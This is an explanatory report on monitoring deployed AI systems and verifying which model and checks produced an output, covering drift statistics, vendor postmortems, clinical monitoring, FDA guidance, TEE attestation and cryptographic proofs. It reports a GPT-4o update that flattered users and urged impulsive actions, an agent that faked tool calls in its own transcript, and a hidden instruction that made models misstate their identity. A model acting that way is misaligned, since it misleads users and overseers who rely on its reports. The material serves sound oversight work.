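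Expert review can work well if the reviewer has the knowledge and time. In the trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a medical model's responses, and cardiologists who oversaw the model identified most of them. But in *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies and found that calls for human oversight often don't specify who reviews an output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it.

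### The cost of abstaining too often

A system judged only on its error rate can score better by withholding more output. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a repair system can keep improving its hallucination score by deleting more text. Users who get too many refusals may also turn to a less reliable source.

In some uses, though, a refusal costs much less than an error. A pharmacy assistant that declines to give a dose sends the customer to a pharmacist a few metres away, while a wrong dose could injure someone. Suppose a right answer is worth v, a wrong one does harm m, and a refusal is worth nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, the system should refuse when p × m exceeds (1 − p) × v, which means

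p > v / (v + m)

If an error does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should refuse when the probability of error is above 5%. When refusing also does harm, for example by delaying urgent help, the system should accept a higher risk of error before it refuses.

The same detector can be worth using in one product but not in another, depending on how often the answers are right and how much harm errors do. In the SimpleQA halting experiment, stopping doubtful answers removed about four wrong answers for every right one, so it is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. If the detector stopped the same shares of right and wrong answers in a product where 95% of answers are right, it would remove about 13 right answers for every wrong one. That might be acceptable for drug doses, but few people would tolerate it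 in a general assistant.

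## Monitoring behaviour over days and months

A detector that scores one output at a time can miss a change in the whole system. Suppose a model's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, while its detector still catches 72% of wrong outputs and flags 10% of correct ones. The share of outputs it flags rises only from 11.2% to 12.5%. Reviewers who see only individual flags have little reason to suspect a problem, even though twice as many errors reach users.

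Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or error rate. It can be slow, as when customers gradually start asking about a new product, or sudden, as when a software update goes wrong. Sending the system the same test prompts at regular intervals can reveal changes in its behaviour, but not changes in what users ask.

| What changes | Example | Do fixed test prompts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
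| Users' inputs | A tax assistant gets harder questions near the filing deadline | No, because the test prompts stay the same |
| The world | A new tax rate makes yesterday's correct answer wrong | Only if someone updates the expected answers |
| The model version | The provider retrains the model and keeps its name | Usually, if the change affects the tested skills |
| The prompt or documents | Someone replaces a manual in the search collection | Only if the tests go through the whole product |
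| The serving software | An update garbles some of the outputs | Only if the tests reach the affected servers |

The operator controls only some of the changes to a deployed system. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers update weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, while the businesses that build on a model change the documents and prompts it uses. A system may therefore have changed within a week of passing an inspection. Providers don't always announce their changes, and finding out whether a provider has swapped the model requires separate tests.

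### Setting up the monitoring

Monitoring starts with a baseline from a period when the system works acceptably. The operator records the model version, prompt, settings, document collection and detector version, then labels a random sample of outputs to estimate the error rate. This estimate is uncertain. If 20 of 1,000 sampled outputs are wrong, the true rate could be between about 1.2% and 3.1%.

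The operator then sends a fixed set of test prompts on a schedule, perhaps every night, and compares each answer with the earlier one to the same prompt. Suppose the model answered 450 of 500 prompts correctly last month and 435 today. A test that treats these as two unrelated samples can't rule out chance, since a drop this large would occur about 7% of the time without any real change. But if 20 prompts went from right to wrong and only 5 from wrong to right, chance is an unlikely explanation. Random variation should move prompts in both directions equally often, so at least 20 of the 25 changes would be for the worse only about twice in 1,000 tries.

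Test prompts become less representative as users' questions change, so someone also has to label a random sample of real outputs every week, including those the detector passed.

Other signals are easy to collect for every output, including the flag rate, the refusal rate, the average answer length, and how often users correct an answer or ask again. None of them measures the error rate, and users can't correct mistakes they don't notice, but a sudden change in any of them is a reason to label more outputs. Operators should also break the figures down by language, server and software version, because a fault that affects one small group may not show up in the overall average.

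### How many outputs to label

Suppose the baseline error rate p₀ is 2% and the operator wants to notice a rise to p₁ = 4%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate has doubled (80% power). The number of outputs to label is approximately

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

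Here z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842 cut off the upper 5% and 20% of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is 1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.196 = 0.395. Dividing it by 0.02 and squaring the result gives about 390.

A sample of that size should contain about 8 wrong outputs at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and the operator raises an alarm at 13 or more. At 20 labels a day, the sample takes almost three weeks to collect. Detecting a jump to 10% takes only about 40 labels. The formula assumes that the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the operator estimates the baseline from another sample of the same size, each sample needs about 900 outputs.

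### Testing more than once

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. An operator who tests a new sample every week has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in twelve weeks, and a 93% chance in a year. Adding new labels to the same sample each day and retesting the whole sample also raises the risk, but more slowly, because each test reuses the labels from earlier tests.

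A sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the data, so the operator can check the result after every label. Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score of how much better the labels fit an error rate of 4% than one of 2%. Each wrong output adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.69 to the score, and each correct one adds ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.02. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the operator raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77. If the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56 first, the operator concludes that the rate has not doubled. If the true rate is 2% or 4%, the test reaches a decision after fewer than 300 labels on average, compared with 390 for the fixed sample.

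This test ends with a decision, but a live system can go wrong at any time. If the operator kept the score running, months of good outputs would push it far below zero, and a later rise in errors would take a long time to bring it back up. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by resetting the score to zero whenever it would turn negative. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

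### When the detector changes

The flag rate can rise because the detector has changed, even if the model hasn't. For example, a vendor may update the language model that serves as a judge. If the detector's false positive rate rises from 10% to 11% while the error rate stays at 2%, the flag rate goes from 11.2% to 12.2%, almost the same rise as when the error rate doubled.

To tell whether the detector or the model's outputs have changed, the operator can keep a few hundred old outputs with their labels and scores, and rerun the detector on them from time to time. Those outputs are fixed, so different scores mean the detector has changed. If the scores stay the same, the cause lies in the new outputs. The model may have got worse, or users may be asking harder questions, and the fixed test prompts help to distinguish these explanations.

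This check is harder with detectors that use the model's own probabilities or activations. A new model version produces different values for the same text, so the detector's scores can shift even when the detector itself has not changed.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explained how faults in the company's serving software had made Claude's answers worse since early August. None of the faults involved a new model.

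The earliest bug began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. These misrouted requests got worse answers. At first the bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers misrouted more of them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. The share of misrouted requests was much lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

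On 25 August, a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips began causing models to assign high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

At about the same time, another update exposed a bug in the compiler for those chips, which could drop the most probable next token from consideration. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and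 suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. The company did not publish the share of requests affected by this bug or by the stray characters.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company says it also relied too heavily on noisy tests. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

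The routing bug was very hard to find in an overall average because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose that misrouting raised the error rate from 2% to 22%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would have been 2.16%, and an operator would have needed nearly 50,000 labelled outputs to detect the change with 80% power. In the worst hour, the overall rate would have been 5.2%, and about 170 labelled outputs would have been enough. If all the outputs had come from misrouted requests, about 15 would have been enough at any time, which is a strong reason to record which server handled each request.

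Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and had rolled back the other changes by 12 September. It switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient, and added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters. It also developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software. It said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems and build better tools for investigating user reports.

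### A sycophantic GPT-4o

A model can also start to behave badly while every server works correctly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

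OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provisionally attributes the sycophancy to several changes combined in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

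The update did well in most tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

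User ratings were a poor way to detect the problem in this case because they had probably contributed to it. A sycophantic model may well get more approval and fewer corrections, so an operator who tracks only approval and corrections could mistake the decline for an improvement. A more direct test is to send prompts in which the user is plainly wrong and count how often the model agrees.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had not proactively announced this one and its release notes had included too little information about what had changed.

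### Claude Code in 2026

A similar decline in spring 2026 came from changes to a product built around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses could make the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
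- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

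Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction about length. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop. The forgetting bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce.

The changes did not affect the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Nightly test prompts sent through the API would therefore have shown nothing unusual while people using Claude Code were getting worse results. To catch such a problem, an operator has to test the product that people use. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every system prompt change on each model, and to more gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

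InfoQ (2026) reports that an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, found signs of the decline in 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from doing research first to editing first. An operator could track this kind of change without knowing the correct answers, for example by counting how many files an agent reads before its first edit and following the average from week to week. A drop would be a reason to start checking the agent's work, though it wouldn't prove that the work had got worse.

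### Medical models and missing answers

In medicine, the true answer often arrives late or never. A biopsy may confirm or rule out a suspected cancer weeks after the scan, by which time the patient may have gone to another hospital. Doctors also tend to investigate flagged patients more thoroughly than cleared ones, so they find more of a model's false alarms than of its missed cases. Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a mistake, because doctors may prevent the deterioration that the model predicted.

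Hospitals can estimate a model's performance without new labels if they make an assumption instead. One method assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 to its answers on four scans, its expected accuracy is their average, 81%. But a new scanner could make the model confidently wrong, and the estimate would stay high while accuracy fell.

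Another method estimates current accuracy by adjusting past results to the current mix of cases. Suppose a model is right on 90% of scans from one machine and 70% from another, and the second machine's share of scans rises from 10% to 50%. Expected accuracy falls from 88% to 80%. This estimate assumes that accuracy on scans from each machine hasn't changed.

A hospital can also compare the model with others that do the same job. Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford did this in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) for a commercial product, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that detects bleeding in the brain. They trained five models on a public collection of 18,370 CT studies, then ran these models and the product on 2,919 studies from their own institution, 45% of which showed bleeding. The method needs only the product's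 final output, so it works even though the product's internals are secret.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong in 592 studies, or 20%. Flagging every study with any disagreement would have caught 77% of these errors but also flagged 36% of the correct results. Even when all five models agreed with the product, it was wrong 8.5% of the time, mostly because a bleed was extremely subtle or something else looked very much like one. Fang and colleagues are particularly concerned about these cases because full agreement could give doctors false confidence.

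They therefore chose stricter rules for sending a scan back for closer review. A positive result goes back if at most two of the five models agree with it, and a negative result only if none does. The benefit depends on how common bleeding is. When 5% of patients have a bleed, reviewing doubtful positive results would improve accuracy on positives by 38% compared with the product alone, with a false alarm rate of 0.14%. For negative results, which were already 98% accurate, the improvement would be 0.41% and the false alarm rate 1.4%. These estimates assume that the radiologist is always right on the second look. They also come from resampled past scans, so they don't show how radiologists would respond in daily work.

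The researchers also propose that hospitals track agreement by day or week to detect drift, but they did not test this. If agreement fell after a hospital bought a new scanner, it could mean that the product had become less accurate, or that the five monitoring models had. A change in the patients could also affect agreement. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that the method's performance differed by gender, age and race.

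### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's guidance on AI devices mostly recommends monitoring after release, whereas the EU has written some monitoring duties into law. The FDA's main document is a draft from January 2025 that covers a device's whole life, from design to use. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft encourages developers to set up robust performance monitoring that can identify drift. Chen (2026), a guide for device makers, still called it a draft in May 2026. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for guidance the agency intends to publish as resources permit.

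The FDA has also explained how a manufacturer can get permission for changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model, and the performance the device must reach afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then make those changes to an approved device without a further application, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final, non-binding guidance on these plans in August 2025.

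Many of the FDA's current requests are for advice. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes a request for views on which measures and periods to use, when experts should review outputs, and how to include clinical outcomes and user feedback. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with questions on monitoring after release and other topics. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

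The agency also lacks a central way to track how AI devices perform once hospitals use them, although it has authorised more than 1,600. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the agency has now contracted for a system to do this.

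## Proving which model and checks produced an output

A customer who sends a request to a remote model can't see what produced the text that comes back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several reasons why it might not be the advertised model. A smaller model costs less to run, and so does a quantized copy, whose weights the provider has rounded to save memory. A busy provider may also send some requests to whichever model has spare capacity. The customer can't see whether the provider ran the checks it promised, either. A provider could say it runs a hallucination detector on every answer but run it on only one in ten.

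Either kind of substitution undermines the evidence from testing. An error rate measured on one model is weak evidence of another's, and a detector's recall is irrelevant to an answer the detector never scored.

### Testing a provider from outside

Asking a model its name is the easiest test, but Cai and colleagues undermined it with a hidden instruction that told other companies' models they were Meta's LLaMA. They also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized copy, but accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

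Statistical tests do better because they compare many answers at once. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers to the same prompts from a provider and from a reference copy of the model. They then counted how many tokens matched, position by position, in each pair of answers to the same prompt. If both sets come from the same model, a mixed pair should match about as well as a pair from one set. The test statistic is

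D = (average match within the reference set) + (average match within the provider's set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

Suppose two answers from the same set match in 12 of 50 positions on average, but two answers from different sets match in only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D each time.

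With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven of the services gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

A difference doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model, because honest providers also choose their own temperature, system prompt and penalties for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to allow for such choices. It runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model and computes

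z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprise of token t, or minus the logarithm of its probability. H_t is the expected surprise at that position (the token entropy), and σ_t² is the variance of that surprise. Ordinary settings tend to shift the scores of all answers together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are more than the real model produces under a range of ordinary settings.

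With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that the company classed as honest. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The test almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. It never caught this substitute at 10% substitution and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. Gao's test, adapted to tolerate the same honest variation, had no power against 10% substitution on short answers.

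Quantization can also be hard to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested for a 4-bit model sold as a 16-bit one and found that detection depended on the prompt. With a prompt that allowed many different replies, the test flagged 42% of the 4-bit model's answers. At that rate, about 72 queries would be enough to catch a provider that swapped one request in ten. With a prompt that had more predictable replies, the test flagged only 6%, barely more than the false positive rate of about 5%.

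These tests have limits that more queries won't remove. API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, which customers of closed models don't have, so they can only compare a service's answers with its past ones. A dishonest provider may recognise test prompts and send them to the claimed model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao's test to resellers of well-known models, warns that passing doesn't prove a reseller is supplying the model it claims to. Because the tests use batches of answers, they can't establish which model wrote any particular answer.

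### Why identical models give different numbers

An auditor who has the model's weights could, in principle, rerun a request and check whether the outputs match exactly. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. The services' outputs never exactly matched the outputs from the researchers' own copies.

Rounding can make the same model produce different outputs from the same input. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 down to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. Graphics processors keep more digits but add thousands of numbers at a time, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests processed together (the batch size). The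 differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

Most of this variation is predictable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) got identical results on repeated runs by keeping the chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between chips the same. Some quantized models still gave varying results because their software added partial results in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so an auditor doesn't need the same hardware. The provider would have to record the conditions of each run, including the batch size at every step, and give the auditor the weights.

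A provider can instead use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that one such method slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and that its results still depend on the type of chip. Auditors who compare providers with different equipment will therefore probably still have to tolerate small numerical differences, according to *DiFR* (2025). That tolerance leaves a dishonest provider some room to make small changes.

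### Hardware attestation

Attestation here means signed evidence of which model and software produced an output. (Auditors also use the word for reports such as SOC 2, which concern an organisation's controls.) This evidence relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or change. The processor signs the evidence with a secret key it contains, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

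Attestation also needs hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. A provider can therefore publish the hash of its weights without revealing them. To attest an answer:

1. The processor loads the serving program into the TEE and hashes its code.
2. The program loads the model and hashes its weights.
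3. The customer's software sends the request with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The model answers, and the program hashes the request and the answer.
5. The TEE signs the hashes and the nonce.
6. The customer's software checks the signature, the nonce, and the hashes of the request and answer it has. It then compares the code and weight hashes with the published ones.

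Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic version, which covers only the program, as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The nonce prevents a provider from reusing an old signature. The signed data for an attested answer also include the hashes of the weights, request and answer. Matching hashes prove only that the files are the same as the published ones, so someone still has to inspect the published code.

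### Connecting a test result to later answers

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) extended this procedure to safety tests. An auditor sends encrypted test questions and code to a TEE, and the model's owner sends the encrypted model, so neither sees the other's secrets. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, questions and test code. The statement goes into a public log.

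When the provider later serves the model, another TEE retrieves the statement and starts only if the model's hash matches the one in it. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the test score. A customer can check that the answer came from the model that received that score.

The prototype was slow because its TEE had no graphics processor. Running a small Llama model, it generated 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary graphics processor generated 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12 for the same number of tokens, so the attested version cost about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from using a CPU, which even without a TEE cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor (the paper's headline figure). The TEE itself about doubled the cost.

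Nvidia's recent graphics processors can run in a TEE themselves, which adds far less overhead. Cai and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one. The TEE cut the number of tokens per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a quantized copy of the model because of memory limits. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, while the unquantized model scored 58.9%, though with more room for context. Their design lets a provider serve the full model based on a test of the quantized copy. The signatures prove that the copy was made from the full model, but not that the two make the same mistakes.

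### Signing the checks

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies attestation to agents and the checks on their actions. A planning model first turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls. Another model carries out the plan, and a monitoring program compares each call it proposes with the list. If a call would send personal data to an outsider, a separate judge model decides whether data protection or health privacy law allows it. The models and the monitoring program all run inside TEEs.

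KNOX signs two kinds of statement that matter for run-time detection. One connects a model's weights, input and output. The other records a check, including the proposed action, the rules applied and the verdict. When a judge model makes the decision, the signed data also identify the judge, its prompt and the label it returned.

The monitor stores these records in a chain:

c_i = Hash(c_{i−1}, i, m_i)

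Here m_i is the hash of record i, and c_{i−1} is the chain's value before that record. Deleting, changing or reordering any record changes the final value, so one hardware signature on that value protects the whole log. Only the monitor can add records, which should stop an agent from faking tool calls in its own transcript, as one did in the incident METR investigated.

The hardware signature takes about 4 milliseconds, and the extra work adds less than 1% to the agent's running time inside the TEE. The TEE adds its own overhead, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

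The signed verdicts weren't always right. When the agent ran on Llama or Ministral, the judge blocked every illegal disclosure. When the agent ran on Gemma, the judge blocked 81.8% and let the rest through with valid signatures. The judge also blocked 4% to 10% of legal disclosures, depending on the agent's model.

### What a valid signature assumes

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the hardware manufacturer. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine, which is a strong assumption if the party under suspicion owns it. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks, but cite recent ones in which researchers attached a device to a server's memory and extracted secrets from a TEE. Anyone who extracted the key that signs attestations could forge them.

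The signed data may also leave out something that affects the answer. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, points out that a provider can change a model's behaviour without touching its weights, by using a hidden system prompt or software that adjusts the token probabilities. Camargo proves that such software can turn a model's probabilities P into any others, Q, by adding log(Q/P) to each token's raw score, as long as Q gives no probability to a token that P rules out. A shopping assistant could therefore have the published weights and still recommend whichever brand paid for it. To rule this out, the attestation must also cover the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the software that picks the tokens.

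### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can also prove mathematically that it ran a computation correctly, which doesn't require trust in any hardware. Such proofs use random checks that are much cheaper than repeating the work. Suppose a provider multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and says the result is C. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The customer can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and check whether

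A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes three million multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) applies random checks to a whole language model, including the rounding and the choice of each token. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that prevents it from changing the weights later. For a request of 4,096 tokens, Sable proves every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

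The proof has to describe one exact calculation, so Solberg replaced the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. On Wikipedia text, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version and test it separately. But the loss of quality can be small. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of maths problems.

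A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights and other secret data. Sable's proofs don't hide them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so Sable suits open models. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights and works on a 400-billion-parameter model. By default, however, each proof covers only one token. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling or detect when someone has cut an answer short.

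### Checking a sample of the calculation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time needed for a proof from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the calculation. The provider hashes all the activations from a request in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one value is left. It sends the customer that value, which commits the provider to every activation. The provider can later reveal any activation, along with a few hashes to show that that activation hasn't changed.

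The customer picks a random output number and asks for the activations that feed into it. The number should satisfy

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

where the a_i are those activations, the w_ij are the published weights, and φ is a fixed function. The customer then picks one of the a_i and checks it in the same way, continuing layer by layer back to the input. Anchuri and colleagues follow a whole path because two models' activations typically differ only in the later layers. A check at one random place would often fall in an early layer and find nothing.

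This test never missed a substitute that behaved very differently from the claimed model. The researchers tried to forge convincing activations and failed. They believe forgery is hard but haven't proved it. The guarantee covers only models with substantially different behaviour, so a lightly quantized copy might pass. Checking many requests helps against a provider that keeps cheating. If each check had a 20% chance of catching it, 20 checks would catch it about 99% of the time.

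The paper describes a way for customers who can pay two providers to settle disagreements between them, assuming at least one is honest. The providers compare their calculations at the halfway point, then halfway through the half that contains the first difference, and so on. In a calculation with a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the first step on which they disagree, and the customer checks only that step.

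### What providers offer

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated how close these methods are to practical use, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS documented on 22 May 2026.

| Method | Rating | What the four companies offered |
|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation of a model's run | Two to three years away | Google and AWS rent out TEEs, but no company offered attestation through its model service |
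| Zero-knowledge proof | Five to ten years away | Nothing |
| Signed certificate for each output | Five to ten years away | Nothing |
| Signed tool calls and reasoning | Available | Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate output |
| Reports of test results | Available | AWS, Google and OpenAI had reporting tools, but none signed the results |

"Available" means a company sells the basic technology. Anthropic's signatures, for example, let its own service confirm that Claude wrote the reasoning a customer sends back, but they don't give outsiders independent proof of which model ran. A second person, who rated some of the methods, put signed tool calls one step further from use.

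The cost estimate for zero-knowledge proofs already looks pessimistic. Ansari considered proofs for leading models too expensive by orders of magnitude, and two months later Solberg reported a price of 6.4 cents for a 32-billion-parameter model. That is still expensive compared with running the model, but an auditor could afford it for a sample of requests.

An operator that needs attestation now can run an open model on a rented TEE. Duddu and He list Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the cloud companies that rent suitable machines. The operator then has to publish its code and hashes and give customers a way to check the signatures. Customers of a closed model have to wait for its provider to offer attestation.

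### A false date with valid signatures

Suppose a museum's assistant always says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, when it opened in 1889. The museum has promised to run a semantic entropy check on each answer. Ten repeated answers all say 1899, so the entropy is zero and the answer passes.

The visitor's software then checks the attestation. The signatures and nonce are valid, the weights match those of a model that scored 97% in an audited test, and the code matches the published version. The record shows that the promised check ran and returned zero. But the date is still false, and a cryptographic proof wouldn't catch the error either, because it would only confirm that the model produced "1899".

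The attestation still lets the visitor know that the 97% score describes the model that answered, though the test may not have included questions like this one. If the museum learns that its check misses wrong dates, it can also use the records to find every date that the check passed and review each one against another source.

The record also helps settle who is responsible. If the museum's contract specified a certain model and check, valid signatures are evidence that the supplier delivered both, and the dispute is then about whether the model and check were good enough for the job. If the hashes don't match, the museum has evidence that the supplier used something else. The supplier also can't deny that its system gave the answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest similar uses, such as showing a regulator an answer that exposes a weakness in an audit, or proving in court which model was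 driving a car when it crashed.

### Attesting behaviour

Some proposals, such as the signed score in *Attestable Audits*, attest to how a system behaves as well as what it is. Schnabl and colleagues measured accuracy on the knowledge exam, the similarity of summaries to reference texts, and how often the model produced toxic replies. Each result is an average over 500 prompts, so it doesn't guarantee the quality of any single answer that has the score attached.

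KNOX checks at run time that each tool call exactly matches the plan. In tests, this blocked every unplanned call, but the plan itself can be wrong. If the planning model chooses the wrong flight, KNOX will approve the booking. It will also block a sensible change of plan.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require an agent's share of blocked actions to be below a limit before a company releases it. Like a detector's flag rate, that share depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's behaviour. With Gemma, the judge also blocked 7.5% of legal disclosures, so the share would rise only from 9.0% to 10.5% if the proportion of illegal disclosures doubled from 2% to 4%. A less sensitive judge would lower the share without making the agent safer, so a regulator also needs the judge's measured error rates.

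A signed measurement of behaviour also goes out of date when the system changes. Camargo argues that audits should cover the whole deployed system instead of the model alone. If the signed data include the system prompt and document collection, replacing one manual in the collection changes the hashes, and the old score no longer applies. The operator then has to repeat the test or show that the change doesn't matter. Changes in what users ask are harder to notice this way, because they leave every hash the same.

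## What a management-system certificate says about outputs

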